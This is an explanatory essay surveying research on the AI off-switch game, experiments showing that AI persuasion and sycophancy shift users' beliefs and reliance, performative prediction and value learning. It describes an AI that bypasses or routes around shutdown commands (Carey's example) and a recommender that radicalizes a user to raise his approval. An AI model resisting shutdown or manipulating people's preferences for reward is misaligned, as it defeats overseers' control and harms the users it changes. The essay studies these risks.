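If the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the plan could be either good or bad. The person's decision is useful because it gives the machine information about U. In the last row, the decision gives no information about U, and the machine does better by ignoring the person.

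The machine calculates these values from its model of the person. Suppose the real person is the one in the second row, but the machine models them as the one in the last. It will calculate that waiting is worth 0.5, bypass the off switch, and get 1 on average, when waiting would have earned it 2.5. Overconfidence about the plan has a similar effect. If the machine treats the plan as certain to be worth 4, waiting can't improve on that, and any chance of a mistaken veto makes acting at once look better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this is sometimes right, since a self-driving car shouldn't let a toddler switch it off. They left misspecified models of the person to future work.

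Later papers examine other kinds of people and models. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for arbitrary beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, and shows that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) has the person communicate their preferences first, and proves that a machine facing an imperfectly rational person will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain what that person wants.

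*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) found that a robot obeys too little if its model leaves out something the person cares about, and obeys more if the model includes irrelevant features. The paper therefore recommends a model with too many features over one with too few.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that an off switch should work even when the machine's model is wrong. In his example, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and the person knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the machine's reward function, so that it scores the −50 as 54. If the error is present and the risky action is worth −50, the machine takes that action whatever the person does, ignoring any order to shut down. This happens 5% of the time and loses 2.5 points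 on average, which is more than anyone can earn in the game.

If the programmers build in a shutdown command that the machine can't override, the person can order the safe action and shut the machine down if it disobeys. This earns 0.9 points on average, but it works only where the person can use the shutdown command. When Carey gives the faulty machine a route that avoids those places, the machine takes it, and the average result is negative again.

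## Do people's attitudes change in response to an AI's behaviour?

The guarantees that an AI can infer what people want assume that its behaviour doesn't change what they want. Since 2025, several research teams have tested whether attitudes are that stable by randomly assigning people to different AI systems and comparing the groups afterwards.

An AI could change at least four things about a person: their beliefs, their reliance on the AI, their stated preferences and their considered wants. After three months with the dinner assistant, a father might believe that red meat is worse for him than he used to think. He might trust the assistant enough to stop checking its shopping lists. He might pick lentils over steak when it offers him both. And he might want, on reflection, to be someone who eats lentils. The four don't have to change together. He may pick lentils only because they come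 first on the menu, or rely on the assistant more every week while wishing he still cooked from his own recipes.

The fixed-human assumption leads to the same prediction for all four. Suppose two randomly assigned groups talk to different AI systems and are then asked about something outside the conversation, such as how lonely they feel. If attitudes don't depend on what the AI did, the groups should give the same answers on average. If each group keeps rating its own system for a month, the gap between their ratings shouldn't change. These predictions come from the assumption, since none of the trials below included a simulated user, and a particular simulator might predict the results better or worse.

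### Beliefs

A single conversation can change people's political views, though most of the change fades. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Each person then had a text conversation, typically 14 minutes long, with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

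In the first two experiments, the AI systems raised agreement by 13.9 points compared with the non-political chat. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research, raised it by 8.3 points. A simulated person with fixed beliefs would have given the same rating before and after the conversation.

The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 people answered. Among them, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is not distinguishable from zero. By then, a simulator that assumed fixed beliefs would have been wrong by about 2 points, and one that treated the immediate change as permanent would have been wrong by 11. But these people had only one or a few conversations,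 so the trial doesn't show what would happen with an assistant that repeats its case every evening.

The AI systems seem to have beaten the debaters by supplying more information. They wrote 294 words per message, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers made an AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more checkable claims changed more minds, but inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, so people's attitudes did not always change for the better.

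People's beliefs about their own conduct can shift too. Researchers call an AI *sycophantic* if it flatters people or agrees with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their past with an AI that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Afterwards, those who had talked to the endorsing AI rated themselves about 1 point further "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to make amends.

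The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined being in a quarrel and read one reply. Telling people that an AI, rather than a person, had written the reply made no significant difference to these effects. The researchers measured everything straight after one session, so we don't know how long the changes lasted.

The comparison also doesn't show which AI changed people's views. There was no neutral version, because people often took neutral replies as approval, so the disapproving AI may have made people humbler as much as the endorsing one made them surer of themselves. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate experiment with 1,099 people that did include a neutral AI. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to the sycophantic AI didn't blame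 the other person more, or consider their perspective less, than people who had talked to the neutral one. The questions differed between the two experiments, so the results may both be right. Whichever AI caused the difference, people in Cheng and colleagues' trial came away with different views of their own quarrels depending on which one they had talked to, which the fixed-human assumption rules out.

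Some beliefs seem to change only after people use an AI repeatedly. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to make five versions, whose behaviour ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered the final survey a month later.

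After four weeks, people who had used a warm version scored 4.9 points higher out of 100 than users of the cold versions on the belief that AI systems are conscious and have feelings. Most still thought that AI isn't conscious. After a single conversation, the difference was only 0.9 points and not statistically significant, so even complete data from everyone's first conversation would not have shown this change.

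### Trust and reliance

In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, people who discussed their quarrels with the endorsing version of the AI trusted its competence and its integrity more, each by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. They were also more likely, by 0.6 points, to say they would return with a similar problem, although this version had left them less willing to apologise. They stated these intentions straight after one conversation, and the trial didn't track whether they came back.

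Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. Most participants had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and a fourth group used no AI. The conversations were about possibly unwise choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical agreement could do harm. The table shows the differences between the sycophantic and neutral groups, in standard deviations.

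| Outcome over three weeks | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for asking close friends and family for advice over the AI | 0.19 lower | Yes |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 0.20 lower | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | 0.03 lower | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | 0.08 lower | No |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 higher | No |
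| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 higher | No |

The two significant effects are small. Average satisfaction with social life, for instance, was 5.51 out of 7 with the sycophantic AI and 5.70 with the neutral one. The researchers had listed this in advance only as an exploratory measure. The shift in where people would go for advice appeared early and lasted until the trial ended. A simulated user with fixed attitudes would have kept preferring their sister's advice by the same margin, whichever AI they talked to.

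People also felt slightly more understood by the sycophantic AI as the weeks passed, even though the researchers reset the chat history after every conversation. The AI had no more information about anyone in the last session than in the first, so the people themselves had probably changed. A simulator that starts each conversation from scratch would have predicted no change.

Kirk and colleagues found the opposite trend. In their trial, people's sense that the AI understood them fell by 1.7 points out of 100 each week, and fell faster with the warmer versions. The two trials used different models in different countries, and some of the British participants were discussing government policy, so it's hard to say which difference explains the opposite results.

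The British trial did find more attachment to the warm versions than to the cold ones. Users of the warm versions felt 6.0 points sadder when conversations ended and scored 2.7 points higher on reliance on the AI. Their sadness also grew over the month, but mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose access. The increase may therefore reflect the end of the study more than steadily growing attachment. When the researchers offered people the chance to say goodbye to the AI, which would take extra time, 44% accepted. The odds of accepting were twice those after a single conversation, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the long or short study.

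A four-week trial of ChatGPT shows less than its size suggests. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Voice users ended the trial slightly less emotionally dependent than text users, by 0.07 to 0.11 points on a five-point scale. But this analysis adjusts for time spent with the chatbot, and voice users spent longer partly because they had voice. Adjusting for usage time when the assignment itself affected it can distort the comparison between the groups, even though they were randomly assigned.

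People who used ChatGPT for longer each day also ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than participants who had started at the same level. But they chose how long to use it, so something else, such as a bad month, could have caused both the loneliness and the extra use. No group in the trial went without a chatbot, and the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season might explain the overall changes.

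The trials also disagree about personal conversations. Fang and colleagues found slightly less dependence when people discussed personal topics than when they chose topics freely, while Kirk and colleagues found that emotional topics raised reliance by 8.6 points compared with political ones. Perhaps people rely on a chatbot more when discussing their own problems than when discussing government policy, but no more than when they choose the topic themselves.

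### Stated preferences

In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. Simulating donors with fixed preferences would therefore have predicted the first donation badly but the second roughly correctly.

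Flattery doesn't always strengthen people's initial leanings. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with someone else. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, they then talked to an ordinary AI, talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic, or decided without an AI.

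The ordinary AI was already sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for people's initial leanings than against them. Even so, it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that it would push these people further apart. The more sycophantic version moderated people less than the ordinary one, and its results were indistinguishable from those with no chat.

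The researchers attribute the moderation to the AI's information outweighing its flattery. On questions with a right answer, the ordinary AI made people more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. A simulated user who can't change their mind would show neither this benefit nor the harm from flattery, so training with one would not reward the AI for good advice. The study measured decisions immediately after each chat, so it can't show whether the moderation lasts.

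Whether people prefer a flattering AI depends on the alternatives. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people briefly try all three of their AI styles, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic AI less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and Kirk and colleagues found that people liked moderate warmth best. People may like roughly the amount of flattery current systems already give them.

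People may also like a warm AI less over time. After the first session of the British trial, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points, because the warm versions had become less appealing and the cold ones more so. Ratings of helpfulness barely differed between the versions and stayed stable. Of these trials, this one comes closest to testing a simulator with fixed attitudes. A simulator that matched everyone's first ratings exactly and never changed them would have overestimated warmth's advantage in engagement at the twentieth session almost threefold.

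Stated preferences can also change while the underlying goal stays the same. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, tested this with a driving game in which the player loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching the destination. Every participant was taught these rules, then watched pairs of short clips and said which clip they preferred.

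Suppose that in one clip the van drives three squares away from its destination and collects two coins, and in the other it drives three squares towards the destination and collects none. If people count only the points earned during the clip, the first scores −1 and the second −3. But the detour adds six moves to the trip for only two coins, so it has a regret of 4 compared with the direct route. Using the same rules about what is good, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 88% of people will prefer the detour if they choose by points, but only 2% if they choose by regret.

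The researchers showed one group the points earned in each clip, a second group the regret, and a third group neither, with about 40 people in each. Nobody told the participants to use these numbers, but the choices of each group that saw a number fitted the formula for that number significantly better than the third group's choices did.

In another experiment, the researchers trained people to calculate either points or regret, and this also changed their choices. When they repeated the experiment but tested people in a different game, about a spaceship, only the training on points carried over. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret had tired people out, although people without training already tended to choose by regret, which left less room for improvement. Rewording the question helped in some settings but not in others. A better fit also didn't always produce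 a better reward model. The one learned from people trained to count points led to comparatively poor driving.

This research studied how developers ask people for their preferences, and no AI in it was trying to influence anyone. But it makes evidence of attitude change harder to interpret. If a family starts choosing different dinners after a month with the assistant, their tastes may have changed, or the assistant may have started showing the price next to each dish. A simulator with a single fixed choice formula would have predicted the same answers from every group in the driving game.

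### What people want on reflection

Considered wants are much harder to measure than beliefs or choices. Researchers would have to tell people how an AI had affected them, give them time to think, and ask whether they were glad of the change. None of these trials measured this as a main outcome. The long follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues gave people months to reconsider, but a view that has faded after ten months may have been rejected or just forgotten.

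The closest evidence comes from Kirk and colleagues, who measured how much people liked the AI separately from how much they wanted to continue using it. After four weeks, users of the warm versions scored 5.8 points higher out of 100 than users of the cold ones on interest in seeking AI companionship in future. Among people who had only a single conversation, there was no significant difference a month later. Yet the warm versions became less enjoyable over the four weeks, and they had no detectable effect on people's emotional health, social connection or loneliness.

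For 23% of participants, sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month while their liking for the AI fell. The researchers call this a signal of dependency, and estimate that one more person shows it for every 23 who use a warm version instead of a cold one. This estimate uses the sadness measure, which jumped in the final week, so it could be too high for people who aren't about to lose access.

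Someone who increasingly wants an AI's company, but enjoys it less and gets no measurable benefit from it, might decide on reflection that they would rather stop, or might value it anyway. A simulated user with fixed preferences can't reconsider what it wants. If it keeps coming back, the developer will count that as success, and training can reward an AI for encouraging it to return.

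## Which guarantees fail when people change in response to the system?

Developers usually judge a trained system on *held-out data*, which are examples they set aside before training. Suppose the developer of the reminder assistant has set aside n reminders that real people received, and counts how many of them people acted on. If the reminders are independent of one another, and she chose her model before looking at them, Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading the count can be:

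P(measured share differs from the true share by more than t) ≤ 2 × e^(−2nt²)

With 10,000 reminders, the measured share has at least a 95% chance of being within 1.4 percentage points of the true share. The same formula works for the average of any score between 0 and 1. It doesn't depend on a theory of how people make decisions, so it also applies to very complicated models.

But this "true share" is the share among people like those in the test, under the test's conditions. To predict how people will respond after the launch, the developer has to assume that their responses will come from the same distribution as the held-out data. That assumption fails if their responses depend on the policy she deploys. She can collect newer data before the launch if people's wants change for some other reason, such as a doctor's advice, but no data from before the launch can reflect a change that the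 new policy itself causes.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of research on predictions that change what they predict, split a system's performance into two parts. In terms of scores:

score in use = score with people as they are now + change in score because people respond to the new policy

For three reminders a day, this is −0.3 = 1.2 + (−1.5). Held-out data from people who get one reminder a day can measure only the 1.2.

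The economist Robert Lucas made a similar argument about economic policy in 1976. Economists were using equations fitted to past data to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that the numbers in those equations reflected how people had behaved under the old policies, and that people would change their plans under new ones. For example, a government might notice that unemployment was low in years of high inflation, and raise inflation to create jobs. Once firms and workers expect the inflation, they build it into prices and wages, and the extra jobs disappear.

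Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the problem back further, to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so turn out wrong. In 1954, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that this need not happen. For example, a forecast that a café will be full may keep people away, while a forecast that it will be quiet may attract them. If the size of the crowd changes smoothly with the forecast, then some forecast between 0% and 100% full will come true even after everyone has read it.

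### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that founded the field, extended this idea to machine learning. Their *distribution map* gives the distribution of data that results from deploying a model. They write it as D(θ), with θ for the model's settings, but θ already stands for a person's state of mind here, so the formulas below use m for the model and D(m) for the data it produces. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on its own data, where a loss is a score for mistakes and lower is better:

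PR(m) = average loss of m on D(m)

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data its deployment produces, so retraining on that data produces the same model.

The stable model and the optimal model can be different. Suppose a child finishes 70% of pasta dinners and 30% of fish dinners, and a confident prediction from the dinner assistant pushes the child a little further in the predicted direction. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, with values chosen to fit this case, the stable model predicts 75% for pasta and 25% for fish, and both predictions come true. The optimal model predicts 83% and 17%, and the child then finishes 77% and 23%. Its predictions are too extreme, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 instead of 0.188) because the child has become more predictable.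 The optimal model is best only by the measure the developer chose, and here a model scores better on that measure by exaggerating the child's tastes.

Developers usually deal with changing data by training again on the latest batch. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this repeated retraining converges to a single stable model under four conditions (β and γ have different meanings here from those in the formulas for human choice):

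- The loss is γ-strongly convex in the model's settings, which means that it curves upwards everywhere, at least as sharply as γ requires.
- The loss is β-jointly smooth. If the settings or the data move by some distance, the slope of the loss with respect to the settings changes by at most β times that distance.
- The distribution map is ε-sensitive. For any two models, the distance between D(m) and D(m′) is at most ε times the distance between m and m′. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, which counts how much probability has to move and how far.
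- ε is less than γ/β.

Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance at least a thousandfold.

For example, suppose the dinner assistant predicts what share of its curries the family will finish, and serves curry more often when the prediction is high. The family gets tired of curry, and finishes 90% minus half of the predicted share. With squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 2, so ε has to be below 1, and here it is 0.5. If the assistant starts by predicting 90%, the family finishes 45%. It retrains and predicts 45%, and they finish 67.5%. The next results are 56.25% and about 62%, and the predictions settle at 60%, which is the share the family then finishes.

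If the family reacted twice as strongly and finished 120% minus the whole prediction, 60% would still be a stable prediction. But an assistant that started by predicting 90% would alternate between 30% and 90% forever. More generally, Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if the loss is not strongly convex or not jointly smooth, or if ε is at least γ/β.

These conditions are hard for a modern AI system to meet. The loss of a large neural network isn't convex in its settings, and nobody has measured ε for a family and its dinner assistant. The theorem also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before it.

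### The reminder assistant never settles

Suppose the developer retrains the reminder assistant every month on the latest data, still assuming that people heed the same share p of reminders on every schedule. Each reminder lowers the score by 0.2 because it annoys people. Sending three a day therefore scores highest if p is above 20%, and sending none scores highest if p is below 20%, so sending one a day never does.

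| Month | Share heeded in the latest data | Schedule that retraining picks | True daily score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 3 a day | −0.3 |
| 2 | 10% | None | 0 |
| 3 | 60% | 3 a day | −0.3 |
| 4 | 10% | None | 0 |

After a month of three reminders a day, people heed only 10% of them, so the assistant stops sending them, except for an occasional test. Over the next month, the tests show that people's willingness has recovered, so retraining brings back three a day. This cycle scores −0.15 on average, while one reminder a day would have scored 0.4. But one a day isn't stable, because if the developer starts there, the data show that people heed 60% of reminders, and the next round of training raises the number to three.

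Perdomo and colleagues give a simpler example of the same problem. The outcome is 1 if the model predicts less than a half, and 0 otherwise, so with repeated retraining the prediction alternates between 0 and 1. The optimal prediction is a half, but it isn't stable because retraining would change it to 0.

The convergence theorem doesn't cover the reminder assistant because the assistant's effect on people jumps, and no value of ε allows for that. When its estimate of p goes from 19% to 21%, the schedule goes from no reminders to three, and the share of reminders that people heed drops from 60% to 10%. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point out that such jumps are common wherever someone acts on a cut-off. Wisconsin public schools, for instance, gave extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating fell below a threshold,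 and the actual chance of graduating jumped at that threshold.

People may also respond gradually. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) let the response depend on both the population's current state and the deployed model. They found conditions under which retraining still converges to a point near the optimum. In one version of their setup, people move a fixed fraction of the way towards their eventual response in each period.

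Suppose that when people get three reminders a day, the share they heed starts at 60% and moves half of the remaining distance to 10% each month. After one month they heed 35%, and three a day scores 0.45, so a one-month trial would slightly favour it over one a day. The score falls to about 0.08 after two months and is negative after three.

### A stable model can be the worst one

Perdomo and colleagues proved a limit on the distance between the model retraining converges to and the best model. If the loss is γ-strongly convex and changes by at most L times any change in the data, every stable model is within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one. But this limit can be larger than the whole range of possible models, in which case it doesn't guarantee that the two are close.

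*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that a stable model can be the worst possible one when ε is greater than γ/(2β). So if ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining is certain to converge, but it may converge to the worst model.

An invented example with the same structure is a dinner assistant that decides how many new dishes to serve each week, from 0 to 4. The family's appetite for new dishes depends on how many it has had lately:

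appetite = 0.75 × new dishes per week

score = appetite × new dishes − (new dishes)² / 2

With four new dishes a week, the family's appetite is 3 and the score is 4. The assistant retrains on families with an appetite of 3, calculates that three dishes would score 4.5, and switches to three. With fewer new dishes, the family's appetite for them falls to 2.25, and so does the score. After the next round of training, the assistant serves an average of 2.25 new dishes a week, and the number keeps shrinking towards zero. Serving no new dishes scores 0, which is less than any other number would score once the family had got used to it.

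This example meets all four conditions for convergence, with γ and β equal to 1 and ε equal to 0.75. The upper limit on the distance between the stable and optimal models is 6, although they can't be more than four dishes apart. Each round of retraining looks like an improvement on the latest data but lowers the family's score.

A developer can check whether a model is stable by retraining it on data from people responding to it and seeing whether it changes. To check whether it is optimal, she would have to know how people would respond to every other model. In their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note that a developer who knew the distribution map well enough to simulate it could find a nearly optimal model without trying anything on real people. This is a good argument for simulation in principle, but the simulation would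 have to include how people change in response to each policy, which current user simulators mostly leave out.

### What can retraining still achieve?

Two results from 2026 show that retraining still has some guarantees when people respond strongly. Farina and Perdomo's result concerns algorithms that update a model after each new piece of data. Such an algorithm has *no regret* if its average loss ends up no higher than the best single model's on the data the algorithm collected. This is weaker than having no regret by a person's true standard, because a different model would have produced different data.

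Suppose a developer runs a no-regret algorithm for a long time and then deploys one of its past models at random each time. Farina and Perdomo prove that this mixture is almost stable, with a gap of at most the algorithm's average regret. The proof assumes a bounded loss and a deterministic algorithm, but nothing about how people respond. By contrast, a single stable model may not exist, and even when one does, finding it can be computationally intractable.

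In the simplified example where retraining alternates between 0 and 1, retraining on all the data so far instead of the latest batch makes the predictions settle at a half, which is also optimal. Gradual adjustment works less well for the reminder assistant. To let an algorithm adjust the schedule gradually, suppose the assistant can send any average number of reminders from 0 to 3 a day, and that people heed 60% of reminders up to one a day and 10% above that. Each week, the algorithm raises the average if people heeded over 20% and lowers it if they heeded less, in proportion to the difference, and its steps get smaller over time.

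This assistant ends up staying close to one reminder a day. It moves up four times as fast as it moves down, so it spends about four weeks in five slightly above one a day, scoring −0.1 in each. In the fifth week it is at or just below one a day and scores 0.4. Its average is 0, and because people heed 20% of reminders on average, any fixed schedule would also have scored 0 on the same data. The mixture is therefore stable, although it does no better than sending nothing. Sending one a day throughout would have scored 0.4 every week.

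Farina and Perdomo extend the result to people whose responses depend on everything the system has done before. The guarantee then covers the whole sequence of models, but still compares them with a fixed alternative on the same data. It therefore holds for a family that remembers every bad dinner, but leaves out the goodwill that better dinners would have earned. They list as an important open problem the question of when stable solutions are also optimal.

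Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, reaches a more optimistic conclusion by assuming that part of what people do doesn't depend on the model. On a video site, for example, how long people watch a video might depend on its quality and on how prominently the site displays it, which in turn depends on the predicted watching time:

watching time = quality + 2 × predicted watching time

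With ordinary retraining, the model's predictions would more than double every round, without end. Hardt adds a penalty for large predictions. With a suitable penalty, the model ends up predicting 1 minute for a video of quality 3 and 2 minutes for a video of quality 6. People watch them for 5 and 10 minutes, so the predictions are far too low, but the better video still ranks first. Hardt proves that retraining with a strong enough penalty recovers the direction of the stable signal in this way, however much stronger the model's influence is. One can then work out the signal's size from three successive models, as long as the influence stays constant.

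The ranking can go wrong if the site influences watch time more for some videos than for others. Suppose each extra predicted minute adds 4 minutes of watching for the worse video and 2 for the better one. The same penalty then leads to predictions of 3 minutes for the worse video and 2 for the better one, so the worse video comes first. Hardt's formulas allow for such differences, and he notes that the stable predictions then need not point in the same direction as the signal.

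Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that train partly on text from earlier language models. If 10% of each new training set is fresh human text and the rest comes from the latest model, each round removes 10% of the remaining gap between the model and the human text, so less than 1% of the gap is left after 44 rounds. The gap closes much more slowly if the developer keeps all the old training data. If fresh text is 10% of what the developer adds each round, each further halving of the gap eventually multiplies the total number of rounds needed by about a thousand. These are theorems about ideal training with unlimited data, and Hardt reports no experiments.

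They also assume that the human text comes from an unchanging source. That may be reasonable for an archive of old books, but a developer who retrains a user simulator on new conversations gets her data from people who have been using her assistant. If those people have learned to write shorter requests, or have stopped asking for anything adventurous, retraining will make the simulator more like users whose behavior the assistant has changed. Hardt's result is much more helpful for the preferences that the system can't influence than for those it can.

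### Learning everything a person values

Value learning means learning what a person values, rather than only predicting their next response. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the most demanding version, in which an AI learns an explicit *utility function*, a formula that ranks outcomes by how much a person values them, and then maximises it. An AI that knew what a person was trying to achieve could do better than the person, whereas one that copied the person's behaviour could at best match them.

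The essay treats this as a way to define what an AI should do, and assumes unlimited computing power and unlimited data about people. A researcher could put someone in any simulated world, however complicated, give them false memories of their life so far, and watch what they do. This would seem to eliminate distribution shift, because the person could be observed in every possible situation.

A commenter replied that the false memories cause the same problem again. Someone with different life experiences becomes a different person with different values, so watching one person live through many invented lives would produce many sets of values and no single utility function. In terms of θ, the experiment would show how a person's wants depend on their history, but not which history's wants the AI should serve. An AI that is already part of someone's life also influences that history.

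The essay accepts that this would be a serious problem, because if different experiences do lead to different values, any approach that looks for the one true human utility function is doomed, however it gathers its data. It suggests starting from the person as they are today, with their real memories, and simulating only possible futures. This removes the invented childhoods, but the person's values could still develop in several directions. For example, someone who hears only one of two convincing moral arguments may end up with different goals from someone who hears only the other.

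The commenter proposed learning in two stages. The AI would first learn how the person wants their life to go while they work out what they value. They might want a safe place to think and talk to other people, with some help from the AI but no strong pressure from it. The AI would then learn the full utility function only from lives that go that way. The author replied that this assumes people can be mistaken about everything except how they want their life to go. They might ask for freedom from manipulation when they would have been better off hearing the AI's arguments. The commenter agreed that he was almost certainly mistaken about such things himself, but the author thought the result might still be close enough to lead to a very good future.

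The objection is more serious the more widely a person's possible values vary. Another commenter hoped that, without outside pressure, the order in which people hear arguments would rarely turn something they consider very important into something unimportant. Some wants would surely survive almost any life history. It is hard to imagine a version of the parent who wants the child with the nut allergy to eat satay. An AI could safely act on wants like these without deciding which life is the right one to learn from. But even unlimited data about the family today might not settle whether they would rather be adventurous or frugal in ten years.

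### Helping someone who is still learning

A system can fail even when what is good for a person never changes, if the person is still learning what that is. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies this with a repeated choice between options that give rewards at unknown rates. In each round, the person asks for an option, and the robot then chooses one itself. Only the person sees the reward, so the robot has to work out which option is best from the person's requests.

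If a person already knows the best option and asks for it more often than any other, an assistant that chooses the most requested option will make only a limited number of mistakes, however long the game lasts. The same assistant can fail permanently with someone who is still learning. Suppose a family knows that Thai takeaways are decent, tries Ethiopian food once, and gets a bad meal. They ask for Thai from then on. The assistant infers that they like Thai best and keeps ordering it indefinitely, even if most Ethiopian meals would have been better. The family might have stuck with Thai even without an assistant, but one designed to account for their learning could have ordered Ethiopian again.

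Chan and colleagues prove that a fairly simple robot avoids this trap if the person most often asks for whatever has been best so far. The robot usually orders what the person requests most, but it also tries every option from time to time, less and less often. These experiments, like the test reminders in the quiet month, produce data that would otherwise be missing.

They then simulated games with four options and 50 rounds, each paying 1 or 0. They used reinforcement learning to train one robot for each of five ways a person might learn, and a sixth that assumed the person already knew the best option and only occasionally made a mistake. The table shows how much each robot changed the person's total reward compared with no help.

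| How the simulated person chooses | Robot that models the learning correctly | Robot that ignores the learning |
|---|---|---|
| Usually the best option so far, otherwise a random one | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| The same option after a success, another after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each option in proportion to its chance of being best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Options that might turn out well, with some randomness | +2.43 | +1.28 |
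| A nearly optimal learning strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Help that ignored the person's learning was worse than no help for four of the five simulated people. After only five requests, ignoring it often led to worse estimates of the options than having no data. The results were similar when the person and the robot took turns choosing, and when the robot chose first and could decide whether to let the person act. In the latter case, robots trained with people who were learning tried the options at random so that the person could learn, then watched what the person chose, and finally stuck with the best option.

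Even a robot trained to account for human learning can make people do worse if it was trained on the wrong model of how they learn. The person in the first row benefited only from the robot trained for their way of learning and did worse with the robots trained for the other four. But the robot trained for that person helped everyone except the nearly optimal learner, so some wrong models are much safer than others. The nearly optimal learner did worse even with the robot trained for them, which Chan and colleagues attribute to imperfect training.

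People who learn badly alone can be the easiest to help. Someone who always switches after a failure wastes many rounds, but the robot can infer the last option's exact reward from each request. With the right robot, this person did almost as well as the best unaided learner.

These simulations involved no real people, and real families probably learn in messier ways than any of the five strategies. The simulations also make attitude change look easier to handle than it often is, because each option rewards the person at the same rate throughout. The robot's experiments therefore change only what the person believes about the options, and a change in their requests usually means they have found something better. If a year of Thai food made the family love it, the reward rate itself would change, and the assistant would have no fixed rate to learn.

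## What does a system learn to do when its training ignores such change?

An assistant trained with a simulator whose preferences never change can't learn that changing people's preferences can increase its reward, or learn to avoid changing them. If it trains on the reactions of people whose preferences do change, it can learn that changing them increases its reward, unless its objective separates changes they would welcome from those they wouldn't.

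### When the AI can change the standard

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a *Markov decision process*, which has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* extends this to a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, which adds the person's state of mind, θ, and a separate reward function, R_θ, for each θ. A single rule, P(next s, next θ | s, θ, a), describes how the state of the world, s, and the person's state of mind change after the AI takes action a. The model doesn't specify which of the reward functions the AI should maximise.

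In the paper's main example, a recommender system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob rates seeing conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates seeing them at 100 and being left alone at −100.

Suppose the system maximises Bob's approval at each moment. Its objective is the sum of R_θ_t(s_t, a_t) over all steps, where θ_t is his state of mind at step t. The first conspiracy theory lowers the total by 100 points, and each later one raises it by 100.

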